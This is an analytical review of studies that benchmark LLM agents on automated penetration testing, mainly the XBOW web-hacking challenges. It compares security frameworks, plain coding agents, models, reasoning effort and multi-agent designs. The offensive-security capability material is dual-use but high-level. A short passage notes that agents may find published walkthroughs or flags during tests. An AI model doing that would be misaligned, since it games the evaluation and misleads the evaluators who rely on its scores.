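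But the studies differ in ways that could affect the result. Deng and colleagues used the frameworks' default settings and report no common spending limit, so Codex may have had a larger budget. The studies may also have used different reasoning effort and different copies of the tasks. The result again depends on the coding agent, since OpenCode and Pi averaged about 53% and 50%, only slightly above the best older framework. The comparison supports the view that these frameworks no longer beat a good plain agent, but showing that they do worse than plain agents in general would require testing them all under the same conditions.

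### Repaired tasks and public solutions

None of the recent teams could run the XBOW benchmark exactly as published. David and Gervais repaired 43 of the 104 applications, and Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40. In April 2026, 0sec found that 39 no longer started on a clean machine. 36 of them failed because the software packages for an old version of the Debian operating system had been moved to an archive, and the installation files still pointed to the previous address.

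Many repairs only correct that address and leave the vulnerability alone, but others can change the task. Some of the broken applications install PhantomJS, an outdated automated browser, and 0sec reports that a public set of repairs replaces it in some places. Cross-site scripting tasks often depend on a simulated visitor's browser, so a different replacement could make them easier or harder. This might explain some of Codex's advantage over MAPTA on those tasks, though nobody has compared the two repaired copies. 0sec also found an application that builds without errors but fails when it runs, in a repaired copy whose maintainers correctly say that all 104 applications can be built.

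A score also depends on how researchers count broken tasks. On the unrepaired benchmark, 0sec's agent solved 45 tasks, which is 43% of all 104 but 69% of the 65 that started. If the other 39 counted as failures, even a perfect agent would score only 62.5%. V2 scored up to 91%, so Deng and colleagues must have run their main experiment on repaired applications. It's unclear whether their earlier GPT-5 runs also used repaired applications, because no framework scored above 49% in them. If some applications were broken in those runs, Codex's lead over the older frameworks is overstated.

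Prior knowledge of the tasks is harder to rule out. Waisman described the applications as new to AI models when XBOW released them in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) reports that XBOW publishes no official solutions, to keep them out of training data, so the paper's researchers had to solve 30 tasks by hand to get reference answers. David and Gervais found no solutions online in 2025. But the applications' source code is public, and Waisman's announcement links to a page of traces that may reveal how to solve some of them.

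When a scaffold and a plain agent use the same model, both draw on whatever that model learned in training, so contamination should affect the gains from scaffolds less than it affects the 25-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

An agent could also look for solutions during the test. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment from *CTFusion* in which web search raised an agent's score on a public set of hacking tasks from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that the data they released isn't enough to confirm every internet address the agents tried to contact. They used random flags, so a copied flag would have been useless, but an agent could still have followed a published walkthrough.

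## Thirteen frameworks and two coding agents on one set of challenges

Codex outscored the older frameworks in tests that different laboratories had run under different conditions. Peng and colleagues instead ran 13 open-source frameworks and two coding agents on the same challenges with the same model. More than 15 people spent over four months reading the approximately 1,500 logs from this and the follow-up experiments. Both coding agents beat nine of the frameworks, including PentestGPT and VulnBot.

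### Scoring and the common model

The team chose 22 of the 104 XBOW applications (nine easy, nine medium and four hard) and left out pure puzzles. Every system tried each challenge twice, starting from a fresh copy each time. A captured flag earned two points on an easy challenge, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, so a perfect score across both attempts was 130.

The systems in the main ranking all used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, which answers without extended reasoning, so the ranking shows what they could do with thinking off. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers the same V3.2 model with thinking on as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

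The two coding agents were Claude Code and Kimi CLI, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both normally run their own developer's models. The paper's description of these two baselines doesn't name a model, but Peng and colleagues say they used DeepSeek-Chat unless they specify otherwise. They also treat the coding agents' successes on two challenges as evidence of what DeepSeek-Chat can do. Both agents therefore almost certainly ran DeepSeek-Chat, in which case Claude Code's score doesn't measure how well Claude performs.

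The coding agents received a terminal on Kali, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, and a short prompt with instructions to summarize their findings and write out their reasoning before each action. There was no common budget, and each framework generally kept its own limit on the number of rounds.

### The ranking

| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) | Runs solved (of 44) |
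|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 | 29 |
| **Kimi CLI** | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 | 29 |
| **Claude Code** | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 23 |
| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 20 |
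| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 | 17 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| PentestGPT | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The last column, which is derived from the points, shows that most of the lead at the top depends on the weighting. LuaN1aoAgent finished 11 points ahead of Kimi CLI but solved only one more run, because more of its successes were on medium and hard challenges. SickHackShark solved as many runs as Kimi CLI. Only CTFSOLVER was clearly ahead in both points and solved runs.

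CTFSOLVER's 16-point lead over Kimi CLI is 12% of the maximum score and 28% of the points that Kimi CLI missed. MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 eliminated similar shares of Codex's failures. The lead probably overstates CTFSOLVER's advantage somewhat, since the best of 13 frameworks is likely to have had some luck. Solving a single hard challenge twice earns ten points, and CTFSOLVER, XBow-Competition, SickHackShark and Tinyctfer earned all their hard-challenge points on the same one. The paper's tables also disagree in places. For example, its count of successes by difficulty would give Kimi CLI 76 points instead of 72.

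The lowest-scoring frameworks trailed the coding agents by too much for luck to explain. VulnBot solved 27% of its runs and PentestGPT 20%, while the coding agents solved 61% and 66% with the same model. These older designs had a strongly negative scaffold gain here, which supports the earlier comparison with Codex. Extended reasoning can't be the cause, because thinking was off. The PentestGPT in this test was a community project's automated version of the 2023 design, so its last place is weak evidence about the current software, in which Deng and colleagues let a coding agent do the work.

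Peng and colleagues emphasize that three of the six best frameworks on easy and medium challenges ran as single agents: XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI. XBow-Competition is built on Kimi CLI and Tinyctfer on Claude Code, so their scores may come as much from a well-made coding agent as from using a single agent. CyberStrikeAI, the only one of the three built from scratch, finished one point ahead of a multi-agent framework.

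Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, also found that an unmodified Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, substantially outperformed all the earlier penetration-testing systems they evaluated. That result reflects both the agent and the model, so it doesn't isolate the agent's contribution as the DeepSeek comparison does.

### What the four leading frameworks add

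CTFSOLVER starts with an agent that maps the website. It then runs ready-made scripts for a few known flaws on every page found. If none of them works, another agent suggests several possible weaknesses, and CTFSOLVER starts a separate agent on each in parallel, with a limit of 30 rounds. Once one captures the flag, CTFSOLVER can stop the others. Peng and colleagues consider this closer to several independent single agents than to a team, so CTFSOLVER in effect gets several tries within one run.

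These extra tries did not increase the number of tokens CTFSOLVER used in successful runs. On medium challenges, a successful run used about 1.5 million tokens, about the same as XBow-Competition. Each parallel agent keeps only a short history, which offsets the extra tokens needed to run several. However, the figures leave out failed runs, in which no agent succeeds early and stops the others.

LuaN1aoAgent keeps a graph of tasks outside the conversation, along with a structured record that links each piece of evidence to the weakness it suggests and the attack that might follow. After each task, a separate agent reviews the result, and a planner can replace a failing branch without rewriting the whole plan. This design may explain its lead on hard challenges, but its successful runs on easy challenges took 54 minutes on average, compared with five for Kimi CLI. It also repeatedly failed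 one easy challenge because, after gaining higher privileges, it kept looking for more access and ignored useful information from the homepage.

SickHackShark also records important findings, and its program inserts them into the model's context at every round. XBow-Competition adds much less to its coding agent, mainly a longer prompt and a library of documents about nine types of vulnerability. Without the library it scored 71, one point below Kimi CLI with the short prompt, so the longer prompt seems not to have helped.

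### How the weaker frameworks lost points

The logs show several ways a framework can waste a model's ability. H-Pentest's three supervisors sometimes gave the executor conflicting advice at the same time. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor reported too little after a failure, so the planner kept assigning nearly the same task. CHYing's planner offered two options with confidence ratings, but the main agent usually took the higher-rated one and never returned to the other.

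Tinyctfer and the plain Claude Code baseline are easier to compare because they share an underlying agent. Their totals were almost equal, but Tinyctfer scored 12 points lower on medium challenges. Tinyctfer makes the model write a Python script for each test, while the baseline can send a request straight from the terminal. In one cross-site scripting challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that the application had blocked an attempt. The baseline received the full reply, which identified the rejected character, so it could adjust its next attempt.

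Some programs also ended runs that the model had not finished. CHYing's monitoring code detected a placeholder for a flag in the model's text and submitted it as the answer. A similar rule in sub-agent-autopt stopped a run even though the model had not reported finding the flag. Models also made such errors themselves, most often by mistaking an encoded string on a web page for the flag, and switching to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate them.

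### Removing the knowledge base

Peng and colleagues took six of the frameworks that could look up security knowledge and ran each of them again without it.

| Framework | With knowledge base | Without | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
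| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |

Cruiser's improvement is the most convincing because its cause is visible in the logs. Its "knowledge" was mostly lists of common usernames and passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the lists, it worked out the right credentials and solved six more easy runs.

LuaN1aoAgent's gain is weaker evidence that the libraries did harm, because it came from two additional successes in 44 runs, one easy and one hard. The agent had completed a lookup in only half its original runs, and lookups made up at most 1.8% of the tool calls in any of those runs. Excluding Cruiser, the average change across the frameworks was less than one point. The experiment shows that these libraries helped little, but it doesn't establish that they usually hurt performance.

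Exact, tested knowledge did help. CTFSOLVER's four-point loss came entirely from one easy challenge with a publicly known flaw in the Apache web server, for which it had a working script. It solved the challenge twice with the script and never without it. Across all 15 systems, 25 of 30 runs identified the flaw, but only eight exploited it. A stronger model may already know such an exploit, though it can't have learned about flaws published after its training.

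### More tools and better memory

The number of tools alone seems to matter little. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115. With the larger set, it solved one more run overall, gaining on easy and hard challenges and losing on medium ones. On one challenge, the agent had a tool made for that type of flaw and never called it. With the smaller set, it wrote more of its own Python code as the challenges got harder. The 14-point gain that Deng and colleagues measured from the tool layer in PentestGPT V2 is compatible with this, because that layer also checked the model's commands and retrieved instructions for unfamiliar services.

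Peng and colleagues call memory management a key factor in performance, but they did not test any framework both with and without its memory. Their evidence comes from the logs and mostly shows that poor memory management hurts performance. H-Pentest began to compress its history at 6,400 tokens and lost clues it had not yet followed up. CHYing kept only the last ten messages when it shortened its history, then repeated attempts it had already made. Tinyctfer often wrote notes but read them in only two runs, and in one of those it followed a note back to an unproductive line of attack.

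It is less clear whether a special memory adds much to a coding agent's ordinary history management. One medium challenge required combining two weaknesses, and only five of 30 runs completed the attack. LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, which keep explicit records, succeeded once each, but so did Claude Code and Kimi CLI. CTFSOLVER also succeeded once, apparently by coincidence. Peng and colleagues still credit the records, because LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark recognized even in their failed runs that the weaknesses belonged together, and failed for other reasons.

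With Claude Opus 4.6, three single-agent frameworks reliably completed this attack, which they had never completed with DeepSeek-Chat. None of them has a structured memory like LuaN1aoAgent's, so a better model was enough on this challenge. However, an agent has far less to remember when attacking a web application with two linked flaws than when attacking a network of many machines.

### Thinking on, inside the same frameworks

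Peng and colleagues ran CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition on four more models to test the effect of the model. XBow-Competition is the closest to a plain agent in this part of the study, since it scored within a few points of Kimi CLI when both ran on DeepSeek-Chat. CTFSOLVER's lead over it therefore roughly measures how much the scaffold helps.

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER's lead | Share of missed points removed |
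|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat (thinking off) | 88 | 77 | 11 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (thinking on) | 91 | 68 | 23 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 | none |

CTFSOLVER's lead over XBow-Competition doubled when DeepSeek's thinking was on. It should have shrunk if reasoning made CTFSOLVER's extra machinery unnecessary. But the increase came mostly from one hard challenge, which XBow-Competition solved twice on DeepSeek-Chat and failed twice on DeepSeek-Reasoner, losing ten points. Without that challenge, the lead would have gone from 11 points to 13. Thinking neither narrowed the lead nor clearly widened it, much as in the tests of older frameworks by Deng and colleagues.

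Thinking also didn't help much in absolute terms. With it on, CTFSOLVER succeeded in one more run and XBow-Competition in two fewer. CTFSOLVER's successful runs on medium challenges also used 2.6 times as many tokens. Peng and colleagues did not test the two coding-agent baselines with thinking on, so we don't know how much a truly plain agent would have gained.

Opus 4.6 raised both scores and reduced CTFSOLVER's lead to seven points, which Peng and colleagues describe as a large narrowing. As a share of the points XBow-Competition missed, though, the lead was about the same as with DeepSeek-Chat. Opus also made XBow-Competition's sub-agent useful. DeepSeek-Chat had never called it, but Opus often did on the harder challenges. On a cross-site scripting task, Opus handed the work to a sub-agent, which started without the main agent's long record of failed attempts and succeeded.

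The results for Gemini and GPT-5.2 depended on how well the framework suited the model. Gemini scored nothing on hard challenges in CTFSOLVER, where it often ran out of rounds close to a solution. It scored 15 points on the same challenges in XBow-Competition, which allows 100 rounds. But XBow-Competition also ends a run if the model replies without calling a tool, which cut some GPT-5.2 runs short when the model stopped to write a summary after about 20 rounds.

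GPT-5.2 may not have been reasoning much, either. Its default effort setting turns extended reasoning off, and the paper doesn't report which setting the team used. On easy challenges in XBow-Competition, its successful runs averaged less than three seconds per model call, compared with 17 seconds for DeepSeek-Reasoner. If the team kept the default, GPT-5.2's low scores are not evidence of how a reasoning model performs with extended reasoning on.

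### Scaffold against effort in SWE-Test

Changing a general-purpose agent can affect the score more than changing how much the model reasons. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied both in a test of vulnerability discovery. The agent receives a real program's source code and must construct an input that sends the program down a chosen path at one branch, a point where the program can take either of two paths. The main set has 60 tasks from 16 programs written in C or C++. The agent can check how close its input has come in one version but gets no feedback in the other.

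None of the scaffolds was made for security work, so the experiment compares general coding agents with one another. Each configuration had one attempt per task and up to 24 hours. The pass rates with feedback were:

| Model | Claude Code | Model developer's own agent | Terminus 2, a generic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | not run | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | not run | 1.7% |
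| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | not run | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Code beat Terminus 2 by 14 to 32 points with every model. Shi and colleagues varied reasoning effort only for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, where the pass rate rose from 25.0% at low effort to 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Switching from Terminus 2 to Claude Code raised that model's pass rate by about 22 points, while going from low to high effort raised it by 13.

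Without feedback, the order reversed, and effort mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 passed only 1.7% of tasks in either agent at default effort, while high effort in Claude Code raised the rate from 6.7% to 18.3%. This makes sense if agents mainly help the model act, look at the result and revise its attempt. With no result to look at, the model has to work out the answer by reasoning.

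The samples are small. One task is worth 1.7 points, some Terminus 2 configurations had fewer than 60 valid attempts, and the effort comparison covers only one model. Low effort still includes some reasoning, so the experiment may understate how much reasoning contributes.

Making more tool calls does not explain the gaps between agents. With Kimi-K2.6, Terminus 2 made a median of 243 tool calls per task and Kimi Code made 68, yet Kimi Code passed more than four times as many tasks. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both passed more than twice as many tasks in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for other models, as in their own developers' agents. A security scaffold tested against Terminus 2 could therefore show a gain of 20 points or more that Claude Code would have achieved without any security-specific parts.

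## Adding a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5

Comparisons of whole frameworks show which one scores best, but rarely which component is responsible. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) added an evaluator and then a planner to a plain agent, while keeping the model, tools, tasks and step limit the same. With GPT-5, the added components did not increase the number of tasks the agent could solve. They made its successes more consistent and cheaper, but runs took almost three times as long.

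### Three versions of one agent

The researchers chose 30 of the 104 XBOW applications (ten easy, 16 medium and four hard). The agents received only the application's address.

The simplest version, the executor, is close to a plain agent. It can run shell commands and Python programs, must give a reason for each, and summarizes its notes when they get too long. A run ends when the executor reports a flag, gives up or reaches 50 steps.

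The second version adds an evaluator, a separate model call that scores the executor's reason for each command before it runs. If the score is low, the evaluator blocks the command and returns feedback on what to improve. After three blocks on the same action, the command runs anyway. The evaluator scores each action in isolation, so it can catch a badly justified command but not an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

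The third version adds a planner. A reconnaissance step explores the application, then the planner names the likely vulnerability and writes a plan of attack. Both the executor and the evaluator receive the plan, so the evaluator can check each action against it. Bouchari and colleagues don't describe any later revision of the plan, whereas the planner in Cochise updates its task list after every report.

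The team ran each version three times per task on GPT-5. They also ran the executor on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, and ran Claude Code on Opus 4.5. Claude Code had only one attempt per task because its usage limit allowed about three tasks a day.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved at least once (of 30) | Successful runs | Steps per run | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
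| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 | not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 162 s |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Executor, evaluator and planner | GPT-5 | 19 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 19 | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

Changing the model raised the total by ten tasks, but the scaffold didn't raise it further. Claude Code matched the other agents' total of 19 tasks with one attempt per task, while they had three. On single attempts, Claude Code succeeded 63% of the time, the full scaffold 59% and the executor 50%. But Claude Code ran on a different model, so its small lead over the full scaffold is weak evidence that it is the better agent.

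### Could eight more successes be luck?

The full scaffold and the executor alone had the same success rate when each task had three attempts. In single attempts, the scaffold's success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher, a gain equal to 18% of the executor's failures. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that structure makes agents more reliable.

The 90 runs are weaker evidence than 90 separate tasks would be, because repeated runs on one task tend to end the same way. The executor solved 12 tasks every time and failed 11 every time, so its results varied on only seven. The full scaffold solved 16 tasks every time, and its results varied on three.

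If the team repeated the experiment on the same 30 tasks, chance would mainly affect the tasks whose results vary from run to run. The difference would then typically shift by about 3.5 points (its standard error). The observed gap is 2.5 times as large, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, although three runs per task allow only a rough estimate.

The gain is less certain to carry over to other web tasks. That depends on whether the two agents struggled with the same tasks, which the published totals don't show. If their results were unrelated, the standard error would be about 12 points and the gap could easily be chance. But they probably solved the same 19 tasks, since the researchers report failures in the same categories throughout. In that case, the standard error is between 3.5 and 6 points. The scaffold probably improves reliability, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost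 nothing to about twice the measured one.

The experiment can't establish which component was responsible for the improvement. The evaluator added five successful runs and the planner added three, but either increase alone could be due to chance, and the planner was never tested without the evaluator. Bouchari and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to the planner, which is true for the number of steps, but the evaluator accounts for more of the additional successes and for 26 of the 31 cents saved per run.

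### Cheaper but slower

The planner mainly helped the agent avoid or end unproductive attacks. It did not shorten successful ones, which took about 11 steps in every version. In one log, the executor confirmed a weakness at step 9, then tried six unrelated ideas before returning to exploit it.

When it failed, the executor alone usually ran to the 50-step limit, while the full scaffold stopped after about 40 steps. Stopping earlier accounts for roughly half of the drop in average steps, and failing less often accounts for the rest. The last steps of a run tend to cost the most because the history is longest by then, which may be why cost fell by 34% and steps by only 24%. The step count leaves out the evaluator's calls, so the drop in steps overstates the reduction in work.

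The cost per captured flag depends on how much each attempt costs and how often attempts succeed. It fell from $1.80 with the executor alone to $1.00 with the full scaffold, while the time per captured flag rose from about 11 minutes to 26. The planner and evaluator therefore suit a tester with a small budget better than one with little time.

Bouchari and colleagues tested only a 50-step limit, but a lower limit might achieve part of the scaffold's saving more simply. The cutoff of about 40 tool calls that David and Gervais suggested for MAPTA would have cut the executor's average by about five steps, two thirds of what the scaffold saved, but it would have lost any flags the executor captured after that point. A much tighter limit would be risky, because solved medium and hard tasks took an average of 17 to 25 steps in the versions with an evaluator.

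### The missing test on an older model

The study can't show that the scaffold's benefit shrank as models improved, because it never tested the full scaffold with GPT-4.1. The scaffold didn't increase the number of tasks GPT-5 could solve. That would be a decline if the scaffold had helped GPT-4.1 solve, say, 15 tasks instead of nine, a gain of 20 points, but not if GPT-4.1 had stayed at nine. The paper also doesn't report how many of GPT-4.1's runs succeeded, so the gain in reliability can't be compared with an earlier figure.

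Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested scaffolds on an older model. They ran PentestGPT and two other modular scaffolds, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, on GPT-4 and compared them with GPT-4 used directly. The tasks came from 14 practice targets, and people stepped in when an agent got stuck. The researchers then added five functions to each scaffold:

- a shared memory of earlier results
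- structured messages between modules
- a check that skips unnecessary actions
- a planner that revises its plan after a failure
- monitoring of live network events

| Scaffold on GPT-4 | Sub-tasks completed | Smallest gain from one function | Largest gain from one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | 5.0 points | 27.1 points (planner) |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | 5.0 points | 16.2 points (messages) |
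| PenHeal | 52.1% | 4.2 points | 20.3 points (planner) |

These gains, which look as large as those of the early frameworks, measure improvements to a scaffold rather than its advantage over a plain model. GPT-4 used directly completed 72.7% of the sub-tasks, while PenHeal with the new planner, the best version with a single added function, completed 72.4%.

The figures are questionable because, for all three scaffolds, the original score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that result three times. Huang and colleagues may instead have divided the remaining failures among the functions.

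The original scores also seem to have been calculated in different ways. GPT-4's 72.7% is the average of its results in seven task categories, but the scaffolds' scores don't match their own category averages, which are 73.3% for PenHeal, 68.6% for PentestGPT and 46.3% for AutoAttacker. By category average, PenHeal did about as well as plain GPT-4, and the other two did worse. PenHeal needed only five human interventions, though, compared with 23 for plain GPT-4. So even with a model that predates reasoning models, a scaffold could improve autonomy without completing more work.

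In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the case for dividing a test into fixed stages. Their benchmark has 12 vulnerable web applications, most of which require an attack of several steps. They built a simple pipeline that gathers possible weaknesses, filters them, chooses one, writes an exploit and corrects it. They compared it with older scaffolds, all on GPT-4o:

| System on GPT-4o | Successful runs (of 36) |
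|---|---|
| PentestGPT with human experts | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% |
| Fixed-stage pipeline | 31% |
| VulnBot | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 3% |

The pipeline matched automated PentestGPT and clearly beat VulnBot and PentestAgent. Yang and colleagues argue that agents left to plan for themselves skip important stages, so a program should enforce those stages. In one application, the pipeline found a hidden page early because it had to examine all the evidence first. PentestGPT found it only after much unrelated searching, and PentestAgent never found it.

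Yang and colleagues then supplied experts' answers for some of the pipeline's stages. Correct lists of weaknesses raised its success rate from 31% to 50%, correct filtering raised it to 53%, and correct choices of what to attack next raised it to 67%. They take this as evidence for modular design, but it shows the value of correct information, which might have helped a plain agent just as much. They didn't test a plain agent, so their benchmark can't measure a scaffold's gain either.

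A smaller test in *PentestEval* compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without reasoning training. Yang and colleagues asked both models to rank weaknesses by their usefulness for the next step, and measured agreement with experts' rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the models what the next step should achieve raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.32 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-R1, so a correct goal helped the reasoning model at least as much. But a real planner has to work out that goal itself and may get it wrong.

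Together, the three studies still leave the central comparison incomplete:

| Study | Plain agent or model, older model | Scaffold, older model | Plain agent, reasoning model | Scaffold, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchari and colleagues | 9 of 30 tasks | not run | 19 of 30 tasks | 19 of 30 tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | 73% of sub-tasks | 46% to 73% | not run | not run |
| Yang and colleagues | not run | 3% to 39% of runs | not run | not run |

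The scaffold scores for Huang and colleagues are the category averages. Each column combines different tasks and measures, so one study's results can't fill a gap in another's.

### Finding the weakness and exploiting it

In the GPT-5 experiment, the planner named the right vulnerability in 23 of 30 tasks, and the agent exploited 19 of those. Neither the team's agents nor Claude Code recognized the vulnerability in the other seven. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognizing the vulnerability is the main bottleneck.

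They report failures in five categories, which contain exactly 11 tasks, the same number that went unsolved:

| Category | Tasks | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 3 | The agents have no browser |
| Race condition, which depends on the timing of requests | 1 | The agents work one step at a time |
| Blind database injection and command injection | 4 | Long exchanges fill the context window |
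| Business logic, such as a flaw in an order process | 3 | The agents look for common technical flaws and don't work out how the application should behave |

The planner recognized all three cross-site scripting tasks, so they count as three of the four execution failures. A browser might fix them without any change to the planner or the model, but the lack of one may not fully explain the failures. In one log, the executor found a way past the application's filter at step 31, never used it, and spent most of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag. Codex running GPT-5 also solved most of the cross-site scripting tasks in the full benchmark.

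The failure on the race condition seems to come partly from the scaffold, which issues one command at a time, and partly from poor understanding. Claude Code could have started several agents in parallel but did not realize that timing mattered. The business-logic failures come more clearly from poor understanding.

The explanation for the injection tasks is harder to reconcile with the planner's results. If the five categories account for all 11 failures, the planner must have missed at least three of the four injection vulnerabilities. The planner makes its diagnosis at the start, so a context window that fills up late in the attack can't explain those misses.

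Later results make it unlikely that the shared limit of 19 tasks reflects fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security, which is how Bouchari and colleagues interpret it. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 99 of the 104 XBOW tasks at least once in two passes, so it must have solved at least 25 of these 30.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, tested agents' ability to identify vulnerabilities separately from their ability to exploit them. They assembled 70 web applications with publicly known vulnerabilities. An agent first had to identify the vulnerability, then exploit it. If it named the wrong one, the researchers told it the right one before the second stage. Two frameworks attempted all 70 applications with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and five frameworks attempted a subset of 50 with Gemini 3 Pro.

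Their headline comparison is 90% success at exploitation against about 50% at recognition, which would strongly support the claim that recognition is the bottleneck. But the first figure comes from the best framework with access to a library of tested exploit templates, and the second comes from frameworks without it. Under equal conditions, the difference mostly disappears:

| Condition | Recognition | Exploitation |
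|---|---|---|
| Without the library | 46% to 61% | 44% to 66% |
| With the library | 80% to 90% | 62% to 90% |

With the library, no framework did better at exploitation than at recognition. Without it, the two were about equally difficult.

Yu and colleagues also counted 51 cases without the library in which an agent missed the vulnerability but exploited it once it had the answer. A conventional test would not have shown that ability. The cases appear to come from the five-framework comparison, where the agents recognized 134 of 250 vulnerabilities and exploited 142. If so, they completed both stages unaided 91 times, or 36% of the time. A planner that always named the right vulnerability would have raised that to 57%, and perfect exploitation would have raised it to 54%.

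With GPT-5 as the reasoning model, the library raised exploitation by 20 points in one framework and 23 in the other. A ready-made script had similarly helped CTFSOLVER. Such templates work for known vulnerabilities but may offer little help with undocumented flaws. They also don't require a specialized scaffold, since a coding agent could read the same library from a folder, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

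## Coordinated agents against independent attempts

A team of agents usually gets more tries at a target than a single agent. If the team scores higher, the reason may be coordination or just the extra tries, and most experiments can't separate the two. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), a later study than the one on MAPTA, compared five ways of arranging agents, and the best was three agents that never communicated.

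### Five arrangements, 600 runs

The targets were 20 small, deliberately vulnerable programs, ten of them web services written in Python and ten network services written in C. Each had one weakness, and no two weaknesses were of the same type. Agents in five arrangements, each tested with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2), attacked every program once with its source code and once with only its network address, for a total of 600 runs. Every run had the same instructions, tools and limits.

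In every arrangement, the agents guess which type of weakness the program has and then test some of the guesses with an exploit. David and Gervais count a finding as validated if the type is right and the exploit works. The arrangements sound like elaborate teams, but the software was fairly simple:

- The single agent ranks its guesses and tests them in order until one works.
- Three independent workers each do the same thing separately. The program returns the best result, preferring validated findings and then the worker's confidence.
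- Three voting peers examine the target separately and vote for their top guesses. The program tests the winner, then the runner-up if the winner fails.
- A central planner ranks its guesses, and a specialist tests only the first. If the exploit works, a validator checks it again.
- A hybrid tests the planner's first guess in one branch and one alternative in another. A validator may recheck the better result.

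| Arrangement | Validated, all runs | With source code | Without source code | Cost per run | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.03 | $0.058 |
| Three independent workers | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.09 | $0.143 |
| Three voting peers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.10 | $0.212 |
| Central planner with specialists | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.04 | $0.115 |
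| Hybrid | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.08 | $0.155 |

### Repetition won

The winning arrangement is the single agent run three times. The workers have the same instructions and exchange nothing, and the group succeeds if any worker produces a validated finding, so its score is practically the single agent's pass@3. Repetition can easily account for the whole gain. Without source code, the single agent succeeded a third of the time, and three attempts would have reached 70% if it had that same chance on every target. The workers reached only 53%, presumably because some targets were out of reach however often they tried.

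Like the independent workers, the voting peers put three agents on each target, and they cost slightly more per run. But they pooled their guesses before testing them, and their validation rate was 18 points lower. If only one peer has the right idea, the others can outvote it, even though an exploit would have proved it right. Wei and colleagues argue that, in hacking generally, attackers can keep improving their agents because the task provides a reliable check on the results.

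The independent workers led the single agent by 20.0 points without source code and by 6.7 points with it. David and Gervais resampled the targets and estimated uncertainty ranges of 8 to 33 points and 0 to 15 points. They see the larger gap as a sign that the best arrangement depends on the conditions, but much of the difference between the gaps may come from a ceiling on the scores with source code. Even with the source code, no arrangement validated a finding on four of the C programs. The single agent made 48 of its 60 runs with source code on the other 16 targets and succeeded in 41, so the workers could gain at most seven successes, and they gained four.

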